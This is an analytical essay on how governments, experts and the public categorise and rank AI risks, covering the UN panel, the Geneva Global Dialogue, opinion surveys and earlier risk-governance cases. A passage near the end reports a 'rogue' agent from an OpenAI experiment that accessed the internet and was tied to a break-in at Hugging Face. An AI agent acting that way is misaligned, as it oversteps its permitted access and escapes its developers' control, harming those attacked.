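Experts and members of the public can discuss a risk without having identical ideas of it. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how a natural history museum at Berkeley worked with people who had different aims. The director wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's nature, and trappers wanted payment. All of them dealt with the same specimens, forms and maps.

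Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that different groups use differently but still recognise as the same. The collectors' maps of California, for instance, showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. Both had the same state border, so each group could tell the other where an animal came from.

People with different expertise can use the same category in a risk taxonomy for different purposes. Under "fraud and scams", a victims' charity looks for people who need help, a bank looks for payments it can stop, and an engineer looks for voice-cloning software without safeguards. They can all refer to the same case if the heading is plain and the details are listed below it.

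| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain name | Fraud and scams |
| Definition | Someone uses an AI system to deceive a person or organisation into giving up money or information |
| Technical labels | Human cause; intentional; after deployment; cloned voice; bank did not verify the caller |

UN India's *AI explained*, a guide to the UN panel's findings for general readers, uses simple names for risks, including "crime", "mental health" and "environmental impact". Simple headings also seem to be usable by different governments. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise a July meeting where participants said that misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the headings of the *International AI Safety Report*, appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking risks. The remarks are anonymous, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese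 officials use the headings.

A plain name can fail to cover the whole category. "AI replacing people's jobs" is much easier to understand than "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", the name in MIT's taxonomy, but it excludes musicians who still have work and find that audiences value it less. Plain names can also hide disagreement. "Loss of control" sounds clear, but official definitions of it differ. The museum Star and Griesemer studied could work without consensus because each specimen's label recorded exactly where and when it was caught. A taxonomy similarly needs a fixed definition for each name.

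### The UN panel's report in Geneva

The UN panel's July report was the first attempt to give every government the same list to discuss. It arranges the findings in seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
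- management, governance and reliability.

The list's domains are subjects, and they cover benefits as well as risks. A health or finance minister can find the relevant pages quickly. Someone looking for loss of control might reasonably try the first, fourth or seventh domain, so the list would not work as a risk register. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

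Five days after the report came out, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The panel presented its findings at the start, but the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains that the talks followed four themes of their own, which had shaped the consultations since January: AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. Diplomats therefore had less than a week to relate the report's list to these themes.

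The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A ministry without engineers cannot check a developer's safety claims, so it may want the engineers first. Its ranking doesn't necessarily mean that it thinks AI is less dangerous. A questionnaire that mixes what to do next with which dangers are greatest will be hard to interpret.

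The governments' own statements had less in common. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, finds no reference to human rights in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The governments also said little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. Access to the technology was the most common theme and, according to the analysis, the most likely to lead to commitments.

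The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue listed four areas of emerging agreement in their summary, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in infrastructure, data and skills decide who benefits; human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few delegations could object to any of these, which is probably why they were included. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes how civil society groups wanted firmer measures, asking for prohibitions on practices including social scoring and mass biometric surveillance.

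So far, governments have used the panel's report mainly as a common reference. It is hard to find a law or budget that any of them changed because of it. Some participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the report had at least extended the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract.

The process meets only part of the National Research Council's principle, because the panel's analysis reached the Dialogue but the Dialogue has no clear way to direct that analysis. The panel plans thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, and its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Dialogue could end that meeting by sending the panel a short list of questions that names who asked each one. The Global Network Initiative's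 *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for similar openness about who shapes the agenda. There may be few chances to send such questions, since the panel has a three-year term but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue.

### Five questions for advocates

Officials also deliberate in much smaller settings, such as a meeting with a lobbyist. For these, the Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy five questions: which actor they have in mind, what evidence they rely on, what kind of risk worries them most, what evidence would change their mind, and whether it will arrive before it is too late to act.

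Between the people who dismiss AI as hype and those who expect superintelligence, the booklet places a third group, who see a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades. Here is how an advocate who expects superintelligence and one from this third group might answer on cyberattacks by AI agents:

| Question | Wants licences for advanced agents | Wants better ordinary cyber defence |
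|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the actor? | The agents themselves | The people and companies that use them |
| What is your evidence? | The July break-in and expert forecasts | The history of computer crime and of earlier technologies |
| What kind of risk worries you? | Loss of control | Misuse and accidents |
| What would change your mind? | Two years in which outside testers find no agent exceeding its limits | An attack that continues after the developer tries to stop it |
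| Will you know in time? | Probably not | Yes, because defences will improve gradually |

The first three answers explain why the two advocates fail to address each other's arguments. The fourth is more useful because each advocate names something an official could watch for. It also shows a weakness in the second position, since the evidence that would persuade that advocate is the harm the licences are meant to prevent. The first position has a different weakness, because two years without a violation might mean only that the testers were not good enough to find one.

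The questions have limits. The third gives accidents, misuse and loss of control as examples of risk, so an advocate worried about lost jobs has to add a heading. An experienced lobbyist can prepare an answer to the fourth that will never come true. Because the questions go to people who propose a policy, officials should remember to ask them of people who want no policy as well.

### Where deliberation can go wrong

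Experts can dominate a deliberation even when none of them speaks in the meeting. In the Carnegie Mellon method, experts choose the categories and attributes and write the sheets before anyone else arrives. Lundberg and Willis's participants each used at least ten of the 17 attributes and typically 15, so the list was clearly relevant to them, but we don't know what they would have added. Asking a few members of the public to comment on a draft list would be an easy improvement and closer to what the National Research Council recommended.

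Everyone in the room relies on the sheets, so a good discussion will spread any mistake in them, and the participants' agreement will rise just as it would if the sheets were right. Those who write sheets on AI also depend on AI companies for data. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a UN panel found that safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies disclose. A sheet should therefore name its authors and mark every figure that comes from a developer.

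The list has to be short enough for people to handle in the time available. Earlier studies used between six and 14 hazards, because more than that confused people. Four-page sheets on all 24 of MIT's subdomains would come to 96 pages, too much for a day, so a government would have to use broader categories or divide the list between groups. The sheets also go out of date quickly. The panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows to between about three and eight times its starting level in a year. A sheet on AI agents might therefore need revising before the organisers have finished recruiting, whereas one on hurricanes can stay accurate for years.

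Nobody appears to have published a trial of the Carnegie Mellon method on AI risks. The 272 people in the Delphi study were experts, and the Geneva talks did not rank risks. The closest evidence is the 2012 disagreement about nuclear terrorism, which suggests people will find it hardest to agree on the AI risks that matter most.

In a small first trial, twelve groups of eight people could each spend a day ranking the same ten AI risks. Half the groups would use sheets by writers who see AI as a normal technology, and the other half would use sheets by writers who expect superintelligence. Both teams of writers would work from the same evidence. If the rankings differed much more between the two halves than within them, the government would know that the writers' outlook had affected the result. Paying the 96 participants at Lundberg and Willis's rate would cost $9,600, far less than writing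 the two sets of sheets.

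## Public concerns that do not match the experts' categories

Participants in a deliberation usually receive a list of risks written by experts, and their own worries may not be on it. A public concern is a worry that members of the public express in their own words, whether or not an expert category covers it. A government that invites public concerns has to decide what to do with those that don't fit the experts' categories.

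### Four kinds of mismatch

Some public concerns have no category. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reported that 47% of Americans think AI will make the relationship between patients and their doctors worse, while 10% think it will improve it. The nearest subdomain in MIT's taxonomy, overreliance and unsafe use, concerns people who trust an AI system too much, but a patient can lose a doctor's attention without using the system.

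Other worries fall under several categories. A novelist who learns that a company trained a model on her books without permission could place her complaint under privacy or the devaluation of human effort in MIT's taxonomy, or under intellectual property in NIST's profile. Each category covers part of her complaint, but none covers the lack of consent.

The public may also not recognise some of the experts' categories. Few people outside the field would know what "multi-agent risks" are, though many could discuss the danger after reading about the Hugging Face break-in. Sometimes only the name is unfamiliar. People have clear views on "competitive dynamics" when a pollster asks about it in plain words. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite, according to The Straits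 Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Even when both groups recognise a category, they may give it different weight, as they do with job losses. Each kind of mismatch needs a different response:

| Mismatch | AI example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| No category covers the worry | Doctors who use AI will pay less attention to patients | Add a category |
| Several categories each cover part of it | Companies train models on people's work without asking | Add a label that applies across categories |
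| The public does not recognise the category | Multi-agent risks | Rename or explain it |
| Experts and the public weigh it differently | Job losses | Publish both rankings, with reasons |

### What the surveys show

The most detailed comparison is by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 they surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. "Highly concerned" in this table means extremely or very concerned.

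| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
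| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The public is more pessimistic than the experts overall, but the two groups agree closely about bias and false information. Among specific worries, they differ most on work and human contact. However, the public is not always more worried about jobs. Among the experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

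Among the experts, 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women, so the average depends partly on who presents at AI conferences. Most of these experts study or build AI, which does not make them specialists in its dangers. Saeri and colleagues record that 269 of the 272 people on the Delphi panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The panel's most common top concern was weapons and cyberattacks. A minister who hears that experts are calmer than the public should ask who was surveyed and whether they specialise in AI risk.

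Newer surveys show a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* According to a summary in Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, 54% of the researchers expected more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public. But 77% of the researchers and 68% of the public thought AI made misinformation worse, and 65% of the researchers and 71% of the public were troubled by companies using personal data without consent.

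Loakman and Lin (2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) found a larger gap when they asked about training models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% opposed it and 4% supported it, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as a burden and may gain financially from faster development. They surveyed only 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, recruited through email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

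Public opinion also changes. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The change in opinion also seems to vary by party. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% to 56% among Democrats between 2021 and 2026, and from 45% to 49% among Republicans. A government that based its priorities on a single year's poll might find that its own supporters no longer agreed with those priorities.

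The wording of a question affects the answers, sometimes greatly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and noted that many people choose a middle answer if they can. Pew offered one, and 37% chose it, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In October 2026 an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% answered "good". More people were negative than positive in all five surveys that Roser compared, so that result is fairly secure, but the size of the optimistic minority varies with the question.

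Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In the ABC poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it. Kaplan and Garrick's separation of probability from consequence explains the difference better than public confusion does.

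Polls can measure how much people care about a category, but they rarely reveal that one is missing. In the same ABC poll, the share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% for rising inequality. The pollsters wrote that list, so respondents could not use it to raise a concern such as an inattentive doctor.

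### Unfinished Business

Officials faced this problem long before AI. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published the results of its first risk-ranking exercise as *Unfinished Business*. The staff who took part compared their ratings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. *Comparative Risk* quotes their conclusion that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks".

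| Problem | Agency's experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low |

The public's concern about waste seems to have reflected more than a misjudgment of the danger. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought there was waste close enough to threaten their own health, so most were evidently not worried about themselves. The experts had deliberately left out features that matter to many people, such as whether those exposed had any choice and whether a company was to blame. They had also rated the risk that remained under existing controls. A low rating for waste sites could therefore mean that the controls were working, which would not justify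 removing them.

Experts, however, saw the danger of global warming before the public did. By March 1990, 48% of Americans called climate change "very serious", according to *Comparing perceptions of risk*. Only 17% thought the same about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. An official should therefore keep a category like multi-agent risks even if the public has not asked for it.

Louisiana State University's law school describes the report as a later "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections. If expert and public rankings of AI risks are published side by side, lobbyists will probably quote whichever ranking suits them.

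### Dread, unfamiliarity and values

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years studying why such rankings differ. In the 1970s he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, as did a group of students. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals ranked X-rays as riskier than the League's members did, placing them seventh rather than 22nd.

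The lay groups ranked nuclear power first because they were thinking about a disastrous year, not because they were ignorant of the death toll. When the researchers asked how many people it killed in an average year, the groups gave a lower figure than for any other item on the list.

In later studies, people rated hazards on many characteristics, and Slovic found that two factors explained most of the variation. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how they divided risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, whereas experts' risk ratings mostly followed expected deaths.

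Advanced AI probably scores high on both factors. People can't see how it works, companies introduce it without asking them, and scientists argue in public about whether anyone can control it. Slovic also noticed that a small accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly but changed the nuclear industry. So public alarm about a near miss that does little damage is not necessarily a mistake.

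Some public judgements are wrong, though. In another study from the 1970s, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who picture a vivid disaster tend to ignore its probability, and that governments that act on such fears may spend money that would save more lives elsewhere.

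Slovic argued that public attitudes contain wisdom as well as error. Lay people often lack facts, but they consider matters that expert assessments usually omit, such as consent, fairness and the interests of later generations. A parent can consistently accept the danger of skiing and object to a smaller danger from a factory next door, because only the factory's danger was imposed.

An official can partly tell whether a concern comes from a factual error or from values by supplying the missing fact. Suppose a claimant fears that the benefits agency's language model will invent details in her letter, then learns that this happens once in 10,000 letters. If she stops worrying, her concern was mostly about frequency. If the novelist learns that the model has not reduced her sales and still objects, better statistics won't settle her complaint, because it was about permission. The test is imperfect,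 since someone who distrusts the agency may also reject its figures.

### Ways to find missing concerns

*Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach*, a 2002 book by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, sets out a way to learn how people think a hazard works. It has five steps:

1. Experts draw a diagram of what causes the risk and what affects it.
2. Interviewers hold open conversations with 20 or 30 people, starting with a request as broad as "tell me about radon".
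3. Researchers compare the answers with the diagram and use a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is in a larger group.
4. They write an explanation that deals with the important gaps and mistakes.
5. They test it on readers and revise it.

In the interviews about radon, some people said they believed the gas contaminated a house permanently, as they had heard radioactive waste does. No expert would have thought to ask about this mistake. Radon decays within days, so a house becomes safe soon after someone stops the gas getting in. People who believed their house was beyond repair had little reason to test it.

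For AI, an interviewer could start with "tell me about computers at your doctor's surgery". If several patients mention that the doctor no longer looks at them, the researchers have found a concern that a questionnaire about accuracy and privacy would have missed. But the method treats the experts' diagram as the standard, so a researcher could easily record the patients' complaint as irrelevant. Someone has to check whether an unexpected answer is a factual mistake or something the diagram left out.

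The International Risk Governance Council, an independent body that advises on risk policy, gave public concerns a more formal place in its 2005 framework. Scientists estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm in a risk assessment, while social scientists conduct a "concern assessment" of what people associate with the risk, what they fear, how institutions and the media are responding, and whether conflict is likely. Decision-makers consider both assessments before judging whether the risk is acceptable.

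This keeps strong feelings about a risk from raising the estimate of deaths, and it keeps a low estimate from being a reason to dismiss a concern. But a ministry that uses a concern assessment mainly to predict protests may manage its critics without answering them.

Public consultations reach more people. In the United States, a federal agency that proposes a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant one. But the number of comments is a bad measure of public opinion. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, and language models make it much easier to write fakes that all look different. An agency should therefore use comments to discover which concerns exist, and a random survey to find out how common they are.

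Consultations also happen at fixed times, while people run into problems with AI every day. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) proposes turning people's reports of their own experiences into evaluations of AI systems. This would suit harms that developers can't reproduce in a laboratory, but the people who send reports may differ from those who are harmed and never report it.

Citizens' panels are slower and smaller than opinion surveys. Organisers recruit a varied group, often partly at random, give its members time to question specialists, and then ask for their conclusions. A panel cannot measure national opinion, but its members can explain why a concern matters to them and can change their minds when they hear an answer.

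### Britain's radioactive waste

The British government used several of these methods after its plans for nuclear waste collapsed. The industry's waste agency, Nirex, had compiled its shortlist of possible sites in secret. In 1997 the government refused permission for an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site in Cumbria, which left the country without a policy.

In 2003 ministers appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to start again. It began with a long list of options, including firing the waste into space and burying it in ice sheets. It then ran citizens' panels, open meetings, discussion groups and a schools project. Specialists scored the remaining options against criteria such as safety, cost and the burden on future generations. After hearing the public's views, committee members decided how much each criterion should count.

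Openness caused problems. A House of Lords committee criticised the decision to start from a blank sheet, because scientists had long ago rejected some of the options. One member of the waste committee was dismissed and another resigned in 2005, amid complaints that the committee was neglecting science. An AI consultation could avoid some of this trouble by stating at the start which facts are settled.

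In 2006 the committee recommended burying the waste deep underground, which most specialists already favoured, with secure storage in the meantime. The larger change was that communities would volunteer to host the waste, negotiate benefits and have the right to withdraw. Many opponents had objected to how the authorities chose sites as well as to the danger of leaks. The objection about site selection could not have fitted into any category of hazard, but the committee could address it by setting conditions on how a site would be chosen.

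The committee also drew a moral distinction between existing waste and waste from new power stations. Engineers would have had no reason to make this distinction, since the two kinds of waste might be physically identical. The committee said that its advice covered existing waste, and that new waste raised different political and ethical questions because the country could still choose not to produce it.

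Seeking consent did not produce a site quickly. Two borough councils in Cumbria were willing to continue the search, but the county council voted against it in 2013, which ended the process there. Britain still had no disposal site by 2025, though the earlier approach had not produced one either.

Some AI decisions resemble this case. For example, a village can agree or refuse to host a data centre. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres. The comparison fails for a model that anyone can use over the internet, because there is no host community to ask and nobody can withdraw from the effects of other people's use.

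### Sorting a set of comments

Here is how officials might code eight invented public comments on a draft list of AI risks. The list has six headings: fraud and scams, wrong or biased decisions, jobs and pay, privacy, environment, and loss of control.

| Comment | Heading | What the heading leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "A scammer copied my daughter's voice and took £3,000." | Fraud and scams | Nothing |
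| "They trained it on my novels and never asked." | Jobs and pay | Consent |
| "My doctor talks to the computer, not to me." | None | Human contact |
| "The data centre hums all night, and nobody asked the village." | Environment | Consent |
| "A computer stopped my benefit and I can't find anyone to appeal to." | Wrong or biased decisions | A way to appeal |
| "My son will lose his job and the owners will keep the profits." | Jobs and pay | Fair shares |
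| "These machines will end up killing us." | Loss of control | Nothing |
| "My grandchildren would rather talk to an app than to me." | None | Human contact |

A clerk who used only the middle column would report that the list covers six of the eight comments, or 75%, but the headings fully cover only two of the eight, or 25%. The clerk would also miss that the novelist and the villager share a complaint, because their comments went under different headings.

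Loss of human contact is a distinct harm, so it could become a seventh heading. Concerns about consent, appeals and fair shares can accompany almost any harm. Officials could instead treat these as attributes, like those in the Carnegie Mellon ranking method, and ask of every risk whether the people exposed agreed to it, whether they can challenge a decision, and whether they share in the benefits. The last question would matter to many people in Britain, where most of the public doubts that AI's economic gains will be shared fairly, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*.

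Any remaining concerns should be published in a table beside the main list, because an appendix headed "other" would make them hard to find. The table should give each concern in the commenter's own words, the official responsible for it, the reply and the date of the next review. The reply can be a decision not to add the concern to the list, provided it gives the reason. Two people should code the comments separately, because a coder who helped write the list may be too quick to decide that every comment fits it.

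### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think concern about extinction has crowded out other concerns about AI. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial and defends taking the larger danger seriously. Whether or not extinction deserves attention, talking about it might make people care less about biased decisions or lost jobs, and researchers can test whether it does.

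Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. They showed some participants five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their effects would be.

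People who read the headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the headlines did not consistently lower ratings for immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment had more participants and found no such effect (the estimate was slightly positive), so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

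These experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make readers indifferent to present harms. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate every risk highly, but a minister who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on benefit appeals. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, while real coverage continues for months. To test distraction in government, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after a wave of extinction warnings.

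Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction from AI have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages describe lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to influence public opinion on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, a government that neglected everyday harms would also lose much of the public support it needs to deal with extreme ones.

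### Rights and technical categories

Adding headings to a taxonomy will not satisfy everyone. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) criticise the usual description of AI risk as an objective property of models that engineers can name, bound and reduce. They argue that this description favours technical fixes over "rights, accountability, and remedy" and hands responsibility to the companies that build the models. Like Bowker and Star, they regard categories as human choices with consequences.

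Their main example is the Hugging Face break-in. Headlines about a "rogue" agent drew attention to the model and away from the people who had designed the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May, two months before the attack. A category such as "loss of control" does not prompt anyone to ask who knew about the agent's internet access, or what the company owes to those affected.

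Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a model can pass every safety test and still do damage because of the institution that uses it. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal.

Companies' own lists further support the objection. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares documents from four developers and finds that risks tend to drop out of voluntary frameworks if they are hard to measure or audit, fall below a severity threshold, or would be costly to address when competitors do not address them. OpenAI listed persuasion as one of its four main risks in December 2023 but removed it in April 2025, because the revised framework covered only harms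 on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

But the same history supports the best reply to Domino and Weedon. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in response to new legal requirements, and much of the old persuasion category came back as "harmful manipulation", a risk named in the EU Code of Practice. While the category was missing, OpenAI handled persuasion largely at its own discretion. The legally required category gave the public something to hold the company to. People who want accountability therefore have good reason to fight over what the list includes instead of abandoning it.

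Categories do not have to be technical either. ICAAD (2025), a human rights organisation, worked with a law firm to map ten human rights against specific AI harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes existing schemes as narrow and unclear, and reports testing its own with crowd workers. Critch and Russell's questions about who foresaw a harm could also apply to the May warning at OpenAI.

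Courts alone may not protect rights well either. Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms are often difficult to litigate because they are widespread and hard to trace to a cause, which is an argument for regulating risks in advance. She adds that risk regulation has known problems, which she calls "policy baggage".

Officials rank risks to decide which ones can wait. If a benefits agency's model wrongly refuses one claimant in 100,000, the error will rank near the bottom of any register that counts deaths or money. That claimant is still entitled to a reason and an appeal. A government can record the loss of an appeal as a harm and count how often it happens, but it should guarantee the appeal by law, regardless of where the error ranks.
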